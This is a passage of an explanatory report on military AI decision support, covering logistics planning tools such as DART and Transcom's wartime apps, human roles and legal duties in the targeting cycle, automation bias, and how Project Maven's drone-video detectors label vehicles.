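# Military AI decision support in logistics, drone-video analysis and target identification, and the part people play in it

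## What military decision-support systems do and where people decide

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers information, rankings or recommendations, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used such systems since the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stop Saying "AI"* how developers have since moved towards machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in large amounts of example data. A person still formally makes the decision, but people disagree about how much that person really decides when software has already chosen, ranked and described the options.

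The software does three main jobs: scheduling the movement of troops and equipment, analysing surveillance feeds and identifying targets, and informing commanders. A planner enters the units that must reach a port by Friday, the available trucks and trains, and the closed roads, and the program returns a schedule. A computer-vision model draws a labelled box around a vehicle in live drone video, and an analyst decides whether the label is right. An officer types a question about enemy movements in ordinary language, and the software returns a summary and perhaps two or three courses of action, meaning possible plans with the forces, timing and risks each involves. Armed forces also use decision support away from the battlefield. One such use is in decisions on whom to detain and for how long, according to the *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*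 (2025) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish these weapons from decision-support systems by who carries out the targeting decision. People decide in advance what types of object an autonomous weapon may attack, and the weapon applies that decision to particular objects. When people use a decision-support system, they also decide whether to attack each particular object. The use of AI does not separate the two, since some definitions of autonomous weapons include landmines, which can work without AI.

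The difference between an autonomous weapon and a decision-support system matters most when the software is wrong. A false positive is an object wrongly flagged as the thing sought, such as a civilian car flagged as a military vehicle. An autonomous weapon will attack the car unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The main safeguard is therefore the user's ability to challenge or disregard the output, and the difference matters much less where users lack that ability in practice.

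The line between decision support and autonomous engagement can also blur because the same equipment can do either, depending on a setting. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system engages by itself.

Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a detected target, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and orders the strike from the same interface. This is decision support, because the user has to give the order. But the software works the same way whether the user has studied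 the evidence for an hour or not at all. Blanchard and Bruun warn that an operator who passively approves recommendations is in effect using an autonomous weapon. They add that some experimental programmes connect decision-support software to fire control, so that it aims a weapon at the target automatically. Automatic aiming removes one of the pauses in which somebody might notice a mistake.

The classification matters because some important rules apply specifically to autonomous weapons, including Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Dorsey and Bo, in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, urge regulators and armed forces to look beyond such weapons to the software that shapes targeting decisions. The Patriot example gives their argument at least some support, because the operator in manual mode still depends on the system's detection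 and selection, and a rule written only for auto-fire would not cover that dependence.

### Four kinds of software

Wood and colleagues argue that much criticism of "military AI" is misdirected because the systems have so little in common. A facial-recognition program may make more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others, while a program that translates and summarises intercepted speech may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious.

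An optimiser searches for the arrangement of limited resources that best meets a stated goal, such as the earliest arrival of every unit, within stated limits, such as the number of trucks. Its answer depends on the goal and limits people enter. If they ask for the shortest travel time and enter no penalty for exposure to enemy fire, it may route a convoy over an exposed bridge. Optimisers often work from forecasts, which have their own weaknesses. The US Air Force uses a program called PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant) to improve maintenance. Wood and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure often destroys the aircraft's data along with the aircraft, so the records such programs learn from may underrepresent the worst failures.

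A detector is a computer-vision model that marks objects in an image or video frame and gives each a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, first brought detectors to American drone video. Someone has to choose a threshold, the score below which the software discards a detection. A low threshold catches more of the real targets but produces more false positives, which can outnumber the correct detections when targets are rare. In an invented example, 10,000 vehicles cross an area and 100 of them are military. A detector that finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of the civilian ones will produce 90 correct flags and 198 false ones, so more than two thirds of the flagged vehicles are civilian. If a higher threshold cuts detection to 70% and the false-flag rate to 0.2%, the detector will produce 70 correct flags and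 about 20 false ones, but miss 30 military vehicles. Which threshold is better depends on what happens to a vehicle after the software flags it.

Data-fusion platforms show information from many sources in one view, so users do not have to carry it between separate screens. MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors, ship-identification signals and social media posts. Palantir claims that it alerts users when conditions they have defined occur. But the ICRC warns that when several systems contribute to one process, a mistake in one can compound the mistakes of the others. A symbol on a shared map may come from a radar track from a minute ago or a database entry several years old, and the two look alike unless the interface displays the source and its date.

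A language model trained on large amounts of text can answer questions, summarise documents and draft plans. It composes its answers from likely sequences of words, so a fluent summary can contain a claim that no document supports. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER application uses a language model mainly to find policy documents, and Wood and colleagues see little danger in this because the application produces little text of its own. They worry more about summaries of rules, where a model may replace a legal term with an everyday near-synonym and the reader may not notice that the obligation has changed.

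### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence from finding and identifying a possible target to approving, striking and assessing it. Armed forces divide it in different ways, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: commanders set the goals; staff identify possible targets, build lists and work out suitable means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. In practice the phases overlap, and staff can return to an earlier one, for example when a damage assessment leads them to put a target back on the list.

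Decision-support software can be used at any stage of targeting, whereas autonomous weapons operate only while forces carry out the mission. In 2025, however, Blanchard and Bruun thought that using it to set targeting goals was still more an aspiration than a practice. When staff are drawing up target lists, the software may flag a person whose movements and contacts resemble those of suspected fighters, or estimate the likely damage to civilian buildings. During the mission it can track a target or suggest a weapon, and afterwards it can help assess the damage.

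A lot of checking should happen before anyone considers a particular strike. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), staff record what an object is, where it is, what it does and why it matters. The object stays on a list of candidates until someone validates it, and can then move to the joint target list or the restricted list. Planners draw targets from a target database, the official record of sites and their military classification, so any error in that record carries into each later step.

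Doctrine separates deliberate targeting, which staff prepare in advance, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that emerge or become open to attack during an operation. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* bases the distinction on time and warns against equating it with the difference between fixed and mobile targets. Targeting is deliberate when staff can still add the target to an air tasking order, the schedule that assigns aircraft to missions, or to another plan. A bunker that analysts discover this morning may therefore call for dynamic targeting, while targeting a mobile missile launcher may be deliberate because planners arranged weeks ago for aircraft to stand by.

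Dynamic and deliberate targeting are open to different errors. In dynamic targeting, staff have little time to build up a description of the target, which makes fast software most attractive but also means that checking is most rushed. In deliberate targeting, staff may have had plenty of time for research, but months can pass before the strike, and a building's use can change in the meantime.

### Where a person can act

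People can first exercise judgment when they set the task. The ICRC recommends that users start by asking whether the software suits the job, and that they use it only for tasks and settings for which it has been rigorously tested. A program built to count trucks on desert roads, for example, would need testing in cities before being used there.

Next, people choose the data. The ICRC recommends data that represent the place of use, including where civilians live and how they move. The amount of data alone can be misleading. The maker of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile with an image-recognition function, advertises training on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this is less than ten hours of footage at cinema speed. The comparison is a little harsh because well-chosen stills vary more than continuous film, but it is fair to ask what the frames contained.

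Somebody then sets the threshold, which is the score an object must reach for the software to flag it. A commander may choose it based on acceptable risk, or it may be a developer's default that nobody revisits. The threshold applies to every object the software examines, and the analyst who later sees a flagged vehicle may not know what it was.

Checking a result means comparing it with evidence from a different source. The ICRC asks users to cross-check outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence. Looking at a second screen adds nothing if both screens draw on the same database. Approval follows the check and gets most of the public attention, but there may still be time to stop an attack afterward, for instance if people walk into the area. The ICRC also recommends maintaining what soldiers call tactical patience, which can mean slowing the process at chosen points to allow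 time to think.

People's last chance to intervene is the review after an operation. It should establish whether the software worked and how its users responded to it. The ICRC wants armed forces to be able to suspend a system until they have corrected and retested it. These steps protect people in later operations but come too late for those harmed by the first mistake.

### In, on and out of the loop

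Public discussion mostly uses three labels for the human role. A human is in the loop if the system cannot take a step until a person approves it, on the loop if the system takes the step by itself while a person supervises and can intervene, and out of the loop if the system acts with no person able to intervene. The labels fit single steps better than whole systems. An officer may be in the loop for a strike but out of the loop for the earlier filtering, in which a detector discards thousands of objects that the officer never sees.

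The labels also don't describe the quality of the approval, which depends on the approver's time, information, training and authority. A person with ten seconds to decide and a person with two hours are both in the loop. An approver who sees only a coordinate and a score can do little except trust them, and one with no training in how the software fails will not know which outputs to doubt. The approver also needs authority to refuse. If every refusal requires a written explanation to a superior and an approval requires none, the arrangement favours approval, whatever the formal rule is. The ICRC uses the term "human rubber stamp" for someone who launches an attack solely on the software's output, without considering the other information reasonably available.

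### What the law requires of the person

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places duties on those who plan, order and carry out attacks. Distinction means they must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may not direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

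NATO doctrine states that calling something a "target" does not make it lawful to attack, and it requires a legal assessment before any engagement. If a power station supplies both a barracks and a hospital, for example, commanders must first decide whether it is a military objective and, if it is, weigh the harm to the hospital's patients. A detector's output helps with only part of this assessment. The label "tank" with a score of 0.94 is evidence about distinction, which means telling military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, but not about the harm an attack would do to a family sheltering beside the tank.

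The ICRC emphasises that the duty to comply with the law falls on people, not software. It objects to letting a tool's output replace legal judgement, but does not conclude that commanders should avoid such tools. Some states already use computerised estimates of civilian casualties as one source among several, and software could also alert troops to civilians nearby or recognise the emblems that mark protected sites.

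### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a car that the software has mislabelled. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because the software raised no alert. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because there may be no recommendation on file to question.

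Algorithm aversion, the opposite failure, occurs when a person rejects a machine's advice even though it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. It can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

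Both terms are relative to how accurate the machine is, so nobody can diagnose either from the approval rate alone. An officer who approves 95 recommendations out of 100 has judged well if those 95 were sound and the other five were not. If only 60 of the 100 were sound, the officer wrongly approved at least 35.

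## Planning the movement of troops and equipment

American planners were using AI-based software to help move an army by the winter of 1990–91, more than 25 years before Project Maven began. Logistics suits software because much of it is arithmetic. The plan behind a deployment is in effect a large table, which the American armed forces call Time-Phased Force and Deployment Data. Each row lists the size and weight of one unit, one consignment of cargo or one group of people, along with its starting point, its ports of departure and arrival, its final destination, and whether it travels by air, land or sea. The row also gives the earliest and latest dates for reaching the port of arrival, and the date by which the commander needs the unit, cargo or people at the destination. When two rows need the same ship, the one with the higher priority gets it. Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992),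 in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description*, put a medium-sized plan at about 7,000 rows and a large one at 40,000.

Movements in different rows use the same ships, trains, cranes and parking space, so a delay in one spreads to others, and every fix takes something booked for another row. Suppose a tank battalion's train reaches the port two days late. If the ship waits, it will be late for its next cargo. If it sails half empty, the tanks will need room on another ship that already has a full load. The crews, who were going to fly out and meet their tanks at the far end, can either give up their seats on the aircraft or arrive early and need food and beds at a port that has none to spare.

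Sometimes repairing a movement plan means changing the battle plan. Skidmore's *Crisis Action Planning and Replanning using SIPE-2* describes how this worked in the early 1990s. The regional commander's staff drew up courses of action, and U.S. Transportation Command (Transcom), which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, worked out whether the forces could arrive in time. If they could not, somebody had to change how the commander would fight, shift the priorities, or negotiate for more commercial ships and aircraft. In a crisis, all of this had to be done within hours. A program can show that there are too few ships, but people with the authority to make the tradeoffs have to choose among those remedies.

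### DART and the Gulf War

Before 1990, creating or changing a plan often took longer than the crisis it was for, according to Berliner and colleagues, who worked on the planning system DART. They write that days often passed between running a transport simulation and acting on its results. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United States began Desert Shield, the build-up of forces in Saudi Arabia. Hedberg (2002) credits the idea for DART to Ted Kral, a program manager at the contractor BBN, who wanted a system to help people plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia. The developers worked intensively on it that autumn, and Transcom and U.S. European Command used it over the winter.

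A planner using DART loaded a deployment plan, then specified how many aircraft and ships of each type were available, which ports could be used, and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. DART ran the plan through a simulation and showed which people and cargo would arrive late. The planner changed some rows of the plan and ran it again. DART did not write the plan itself, and in December 1992 its developers still listed plan generation as a future function. Skidmore wrote at about the same time that no plan-generating system was in operational use anywhere in the American military. People therefore still made the decisions that required judgement, and used DART to see the consequences quickly.

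Berliner and colleagues required DART to support the editing of a complete 7,000-row plan within six hours under crisis conditions, which would give a single planner about three seconds to look at each row. To speed up editing, DART let users select all the rows with a common feature and change them with one command, but one wrong command could then misdate hundreds of units. The developers provided a history of changes and a way to roll back recent ones. They also foresaw that once planners could see the data easily, they might need to make it more accurate.

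DART is best known for the claim, reported by Hedberg, that in a matter of months it paid back 30 years of AI investment by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. The claim came from Victor Reis, who was then the director of DARPA, which had paid for DART. In the tables of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), DARPA's spending on basic and applied AI research from 1984 to 1988 adds up to about $735 million, so DART would have had to save that much to cover just those five years. Savings on that scale are conceivable when a country is shipping an army across the world, but nobody ran the same deployment without DART, so the cost needed to check the claim is unknown.

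It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from AI. Berliner and colleagues say that existing systems already performed all of DART's major functions in some form. DART added the modern workstations, relational databases and graphical screens that those systems lacked. Its developers also described "intelligent systems technologies" that let planners ask what-if questions and find errors, so AI may well have contributed. But a planner who moves from a remote mainframe to a fast desktop computer will save a lot of time even if the new software contains no AI. The developers' statement that turnaround fell from days to minutes is therefore credible as a description of the change in equipment, but it is weaker evidence that AI helped.

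### Scheduling under constraints

DART simulated a plan that people had written. A constraint-based scheduler, or solver, is a kind of optimiser that searches for a plan. Planners enter the choices to be made (such as which vehicle goes on which train and ship on which day), the limits (such as one tank to a wagon) and the goal.

The solver first rules out options that cannot work. If a ship's deck is full, it removes that ship from the choices for every remaining vehicle. It then tries an option, works through the consequences, and backs up if no valid schedule can follow. It keeps the best schedule found so far and abandons any option that cannot lead to a better one. If it finishes the search, it has either the best schedule under the stated limits or a proof that no schedule satisfies them. With a plan of 40,000 rows, it may run out of time first. A good solver then reports its best schedule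 and an estimate of how much better another could be.

In a simple hypothetical planning problem, a brigade has to load 240 vehicles onto ships. The railway brings 80 vehicles a day, the port can load 60 a day, and a vehicle can be loaded on the day it arrives.

| Day | Arrived so far | Loaded so far | Waiting at the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| 3 | 240 | 180 | 60 |
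| 4 | 240 | 240 | 0 |

Loading the 240 vehicles takes four days because the port can load only 60 a day. A second berth that doubled the port's rate to 120 would save only one day, because the railway delivers 80 vehicles a day. If damage to the line cut rail deliveries to 40 a day, loading would take six days, and the second berth would save no time because the port could already load 20 more vehicles a day than arrived. If the ships then had to sail at the end of day four, they would carry 160 vehicles and leave 80 behind.

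Software can check nearly all of this. It can confirm that no vehicle boards before it arrives, that no day exceeds the port's limit, and that the loads add up to 240. A clerk with a spreadsheet could make the same checks, which is an advantage over many other military uses of AI. But the software relies on someone to supply the figure of 80. If the railway has promised wagons that are already busy elsewhere, the four-day schedule will pass every check and still be wrong, and the money for the second berth will be wasted.

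Software also cannot work out from these numbers which unit the commander needs first. Suppose 40 of the vehicles belong to an air-defence unit. On the damaged railway, that unit can finish loading on day one or day six, depending on which train it gets, and the whole brigade takes six days either way. A solver set only to finish early will rate the two schedules as equally good, although the difference matters a great deal to troops landing within range of enemy aircraft.

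Planners can enter such preferences as penalties. They might add one point for each day a field kitchen is late and 50 for each day the air-defence unit is late, then have the software look for the plan with the lowest total. Early planning software had trouble handling preferences this way. Skidmore discusses SOCAP, an experimental system that researchers demonstrated at U.S. Central Command and the Pentagon in January 1992. SOCAP generated a plan, another module added supporting units and supplies, and DART then checked the transport. SOCAP's planning engine could handle only hard constraints, which a plan must obey in full. Skidmore wanted it to relax the least important ones when no plan could meet them all. That is sensible, but someone has to rank the constraints, and a planner who keeps the default penalties makes that decision without consulting the commander.

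SOCAP's engine also did not represent how long an action lasts, so it could report that two operations conflicted over a resource when they would have used it at different times. Such a false warning may lead a staff to drop a workable plan. SOCAP's designers gave users control over the choices. For example, a planner could ask for a list of the infantry brigades that met the constraints and then pick one. Skidmore thought users were right to want to stay in charge, because people have information that is too subtle or too extensive for a computer to handle.

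### Forecasting demand and breakdowns

To schedule movements, staff must estimate figures such as how much fuel a brigade will burn next week or how many of its trucks will break down. In the simplest demand forecast, they multiply the number of vehicles by past daily use and adjust for terrain and weather. A machine-learning model finds which conditions went with high use across many past periods and uses that pattern to forecast the coming one. According to *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (Wentling, 2024), the U.S. Army used AI after the 2024 hurricane to help responders decide where to send medical supplies and how many truckloads of water an area needed.

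Predictive maintenance applies the same approach to equipment. Sensors record vibration, temperature and hours of use, and maintenance records show when parts failed. A program learns which readings tended to come before a failure and estimates the chance that a particular part will fail within a set period, such as the next 50 hours. If that chance is above a chosen threshold, the unit orders a replacement. If the program flags 20 fuel pumps and 12 of them would have failed, mechanics replace eight good pumps. Those extra replacements may be worthwhile on a helicopter, where a pump failure in flight could cause a crash, but wasteful on a truck parked beside a workshop, where it can easily be repaired.

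These forecasts are hard to test because once a mechanic has replaced a pump, nobody can find out whether it would have failed. A unit can partly test them by examining the pumps it removes, or by comparing its breakdowns with those of a similar unit that follows the ordinary maintenance schedule. Either way, it has to plan the measurement before it starts replacing parts.

By 2022 the American services had mostly not adopted predictive maintenance, according to *Military Readiness* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The Pentagon was spending nearly $90 billion a year on maintaining weapon systems. It had issued an interim policy on predictive maintenance in 2002 and told the services to begin in 2007. They had pilot programmes on some weapon systems, but they did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts and lacked firm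 plans for where to extend the method. *Army logistics integrating new AI, cloud capabilities* (Stone, 2017) had reported that the Army wanted to extend AI from its Stryker armoured vehicles to other areas of logistics.

GAO found signs that the method can work. Army and Navy officials gave examples in which it may have prevented accidents, including on the AH-64 Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter. Officials also said that wider use could reduce unplanned repairs. But they acknowledged that the examples came from limited experience and that the services generally lacked the metrics to evaluate results. Several of the obstacles had little to do with prediction. For instance, supply rules were based on units ordering a part after the old one breaks, so a unit with a correct forecast might still not get the new part in time.

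GAO made 16 recommendations, and seven were still open in January 2026. Six of these are for metrics or continuing checks on results. The Navy has done the most for its ships and aircraft, and now tracks measures such as maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures. The Army said in 2024 that its metrics might come in 2027. More than 20 years after the first policy, most of the services still cannot show with figures how much the forecasts improve readiness. The forecasts may still be good, but the evidence for them is largely anecdotes from the people who run the programmes.

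Newer tools need the same test. Army Materiel Command, which supplies and repairs the Army's equipment, now uses a platform called Weapon System 360 that combines data on supplies, spare parts and factory capacity to project how ready a unit will be. In June 2026 the command said the platform reduced weeks of manual work to minutes, according to *How Army Sustainment is shaping the future battlefield*, an article from DVIDS, the military's own media service. This may save time, but a fast projection can be wrong. The Army could check the projections with fairly little effort by saving each one and comparing it with the unit's actual condition a month later.

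### Language models that prepare the problem

Solvers and forecasting programs need their inputs in a strict format, and few officers can write it. A language-model agent, meaning a language model that can also run other programs, can translate a planner's request into that format. In the earlier example of the brigade with 240 vehicles, a planner types that loading starts on Monday, that all the vehicles must be on board by Thursday night, and that the railway is running at half capacity. The agent looks up the number of vehicles, identifies the port, turns "half capacity" into 40 vehicles a day, and writes the limits and the deadline in the solver's format. The solver finds that no schedule meets the deadline. The agent explains this in ordinary language. It may also suggest road transport or a later sailing, and run the solver again with whichever change the planner picks.

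The weak point is the agent's translation of the request into entries for the solver. If the agent leaves out the remark about the railway, the solver will work with 80 vehicles a day and return a consistent four-day schedule that the railway can no longer meet. The agent might also confuse two ports with similar names, or take "by Thursday" to mean arrival at the port. Checking the finished schedule for overloaded trains will not reveal any of these mistakes. Before the solver runs, the planner needs to see a short list of the entries, with the source and date of each figure, and compare it with the original request. This takes a minute for six entries, but nobody will do it properly for 6,000, so the agent should then show only what differs from the last plan a person approved.

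The largest reported wartime use was in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Vincent (2026) interviewed Transcom's chief data and AI officer about it in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports that data scientists and engineers sat beside operators in Transcom's global operations centre and built about 33 applications in the first two weeks. They aimed to deliver a basic working version of each within 24 hours, then improved it based on user feedback. The applications ran inside Maven Smart System, the platform that also supports strikes.

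Several of these tools prepared information for planners. One collected State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect access to bases or permission to fly over a country. Such news can quickly overturn a movement plan. The same official had earlier described using AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. Another tool used aircraft and cargo data to summarise the previous 24 hours for Transcom's commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours. Others estimated future demand for munitions or filled gaps in fuel and maintenance records.

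All these figures come from one official, and the Vanguard USA found no independent confirmation of the number of applications. The official also said that about half of them remain in use. That is a decent share for software built in a day, though staff can keep using a convenient tool without knowing how often it is wrong. The 15-second figure shows the time saved but not what may be lost. Staff who spent hours on the old summary would also have read the underlying reports, and may have noticed things they left out of the summary. If the cable tool misses a new overflight ban, no alert appears and nobody has a reason to check. A sensible trial would have an officer read all the cables on a few random days and count what the tool had missed. The trial would need to come soon after deployment, because building a tool in 24 hours leaves little time for the testing that the ICRC asks for beforehand.

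Estimates that fill gaps in the fuel and maintenance data need particular care. An estimate of the fuel at an airfield is useful if the planner can see that it is an estimate. If it is stored in the same column as measured quantities, the next program may treat it as a measurement, and a crew may land expecting fuel that nobody has confirmed is there.

So far, there has been more publicity about Thunderforge than evidence of how well it works. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, had awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for the system. Scale AI's agents were to work with language models from Microsoft and with Lattice, a software platform from the arms company Anduril that combines sensor data. The first customers were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. According to Defense One (2025), the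 intended uses include campaign development and "theater-wide resource allocation", which means deciding which parts of a region get scarce transport, fuel and ammunition. The system would also run simulations and wargames to test plans.

Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the command's staff then prepared to use the Thunderforge work in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, called it their first use of online AI tools for this purpose. A first use shows that the staff can get the software running, but to find out whether it improves the allocation of transport, the command would have to give two teams the same problem, only one of them with Thunderforge. It would also have to plant errors in the data, then compare how many shortages each team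 found and how many errors it missed.

### How much review logistics needs

Many logistics errors become obvious without anyone checking for them. If a schedule puts two units on one train, station staff will find out when the second unit arrives, and the result is usually just a delay. This is a good argument for letting software make small changes without approval for each one. An officer who has to approve 500 changes a day to truck departures will soon stop reading them and may miss an important one.

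Mistakes become harder to correct as the cargo moves further away. A planner can correct a wrong port in a minute while the vehicles are still in the depot. After the ship has been at sea for five days, the correction may take another week, and the unit waiting for that ammunition may already be under fire. Human review is therefore most useful just before a step that is hard to undo, such as a ship sailing or a convoy coming within range of enemy weapons. At those points the reviewer should check what the software cannot: whether the priorities are still right, how old the data are, and what could attack the route.

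Old data are especially dangerous when communications fail. During a blackout, a screen can keep showing a container at a pier it left hours ago, and a solver will assign it to a ship there. American forces scan cargo into the Global Air Transportation Execution System (GATES), a database that now also tracks it on trains, trucks and ships. EIN Presswire's *Fort to Port to the Front Lines* carries an Army account of the system's use in a 2026 exercise that included the port of Ponce in Puerto Rico. In this series of exercises, evaluators simulate communications blackouts and damaged cargo, and teams must still keep the tracking accurate. An Army traffic manager gives the goal as 100 percent accuracy, but the share of items recorded in the wrong place after a blackout would be a more useful measure.

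An enemy may also change the data on purpose. General Randall Reed, Transcom's commander, has warned that adversaries could manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (DefenseScoop, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*, 2026). A small alteration may do more damage than a shutdown because it is harder to notice. In the loading example, an intruder could cut the port's recorded rate from 60 vehicles a day to 30. Loading would then appear to take eight days, and planners might send the brigade to another port, where the enemy is waiting to attack. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the change, but a telephone call to the harbour master would, unless the harbour master was reading from the same database.

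Reed also wants AI to make military routes harder to predict. Suppose one road takes ten hours and another takes twelve. If every convoy takes the shorter road, an enemy has to watch only that one. If software picks a road at random with equal odds, the average journey rises to eleven hours, and an ambush on either road will miss about half the convoys. But random choices are harder to review. An experienced officer who sees a convoy on the slower road would normally suspect a mistake, but now the choice may be deliberate. To tell a random choice from a tampered one, the officer needs a protected record of the options, the odds and the draw.

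Plans for medical evacuation need closer review than plans for most cargo, since a delay can kill the patient. Transcom has awarded Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $34.8 million for TRAC2ES, the software Transcom uses to arrange patient movement. According to ExecutiveBiz's *USTRANSCOM Taps Booz Allen Hamilton for TRAC2ES Contract*, the requirements include AI for patient movement, resource allocation and forecasting, and a mobile app that works offline. Planners could reasonably use the software to find aircraft, beds and the fastest route. But if there are two stretcher places and three patients, a clinician who knows their current condition should decide who waits.

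## Telling civilian from military vehicles in drone video

When software mislabels a car in drone video, people may not find out until after a strike, if at all, whereas mistakes in logistics software are often discovered when a truck or train turns up in the wrong place.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. A camera that films around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts to monitor, and much of the footage shows empty roads and rooftops. If software could mark the people and vehicles, analysts could concentrate on those.

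In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, Kraus (2026) traces the idea to Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked for a demonstration. A colleague of Cukor's went to San Francisco and paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared, which was enough to win Work's approval. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor also wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to the people running operations. Bypassing them saves time but leaves fewer people who might question a detection before someone acts on it.

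Work wanted the software in use by the end of 2017, and the team got it to Somalia in time. The special operators there found it useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom no one watching the video had seen. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections in this early period were wrong.

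Google had supplied some of Maven's early algorithms. When its employees discovered this in 2018, they protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Maven lost an important supplier because of the protest, but the programme continued, having spread to more than 60 sites during 2018. One Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people who say AI will save lives "don't really specify how", and any explanation would have to start with how often the software is right.

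### One pickup truck, from training image to alert

Suppose a drone films a farm worker driving a pickup along a dirt road with irrigation pipes in the back. The model that classifies the vehicle was trained on thousands of images in which people drew boxes around vehicles and gave each box a class, such as "car", "tank" or "armed pickup". During training, the model predicts boxes and classes for these images, and a program measures how far the predictions are from the human labels and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can label new images, including frames from the drone's video.

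A detection model can only choose among the classes in its training data. VisDrone, a public collection filmed by drones over Chinese cities and suburbs, has about 2.5 million labels in ten classes, none of them for tanks, as Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. A military developer has to add the missing classes. If the training images show many pickups with mounted guns and hardly any carrying pipes, the model may treat every long, thin shape on a truck bed as a gun.

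Good examples take a lot of work to collect. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) used aerial photographs of Utah in which people had marked the cars. The researchers cut the photographs into squares, each covering 14 by 14 metres of ground. Of more than 2.1 million training squares, only 15,631 contained a car, or about one in 137. A detector has to process all that empty ground, so even a tiny error rate per square produces a lot of false alarms.

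When the pickup comes into view, the detector analyses a single frame, often shrunk to speed up processing. Liezenga and colleagues used images of 640 by 640 pixels. If a high-definition frame is 1,920 pixels wide and each pixel covers 12.5 centimetres of ground, a five-metre pickup is 40 pixels long. Shrinking the frame to a width of 640 pixels reduces the pickup's length to about 13. The pipes, which were at most one pixel wide, may now be a faint blur.

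The detector draws a box around the pickup and labels it, say, "armed pickup, 0.62". This means a 62% chance that the truck is armed only if someone has checked the detector's scores against real results. In one step of their method, Fang and colleagues treated boxes with scores above 0.7 as reliable when they came from YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. They required 0.95 for two other designs, so a score of 0.8 would have counted as reliable from YOLO but not from the other two.

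Next, a tracker links the boxes in successive frames. It uses the truck's speed and direction to predict where the next box should be, then looks for a box near that spot. This usually works on an open road. If two trucks pass under a bridge together, the tracker may swap their labels when they come out, leaving "armed pickup" on the wrong truck.

Finally, the system applies a rule for when to alert the analyst, such as a score above 0.6 in ten of the last 30 frames. Many early Maven users saw the resulting boxes in the software they already used to watch drone video. Rewinding the video to see where the truck came from is more useful than enlarging the picture, which adds no detail. The earlier footage might show the driver loading pipes at a farm, which the detector could not get from a single frame.

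### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of a detector's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of the military vehicles present that it finds. An analyst looking at an alert needs to know the precision, and a commander worried about an undetected tank needs to know the recall.

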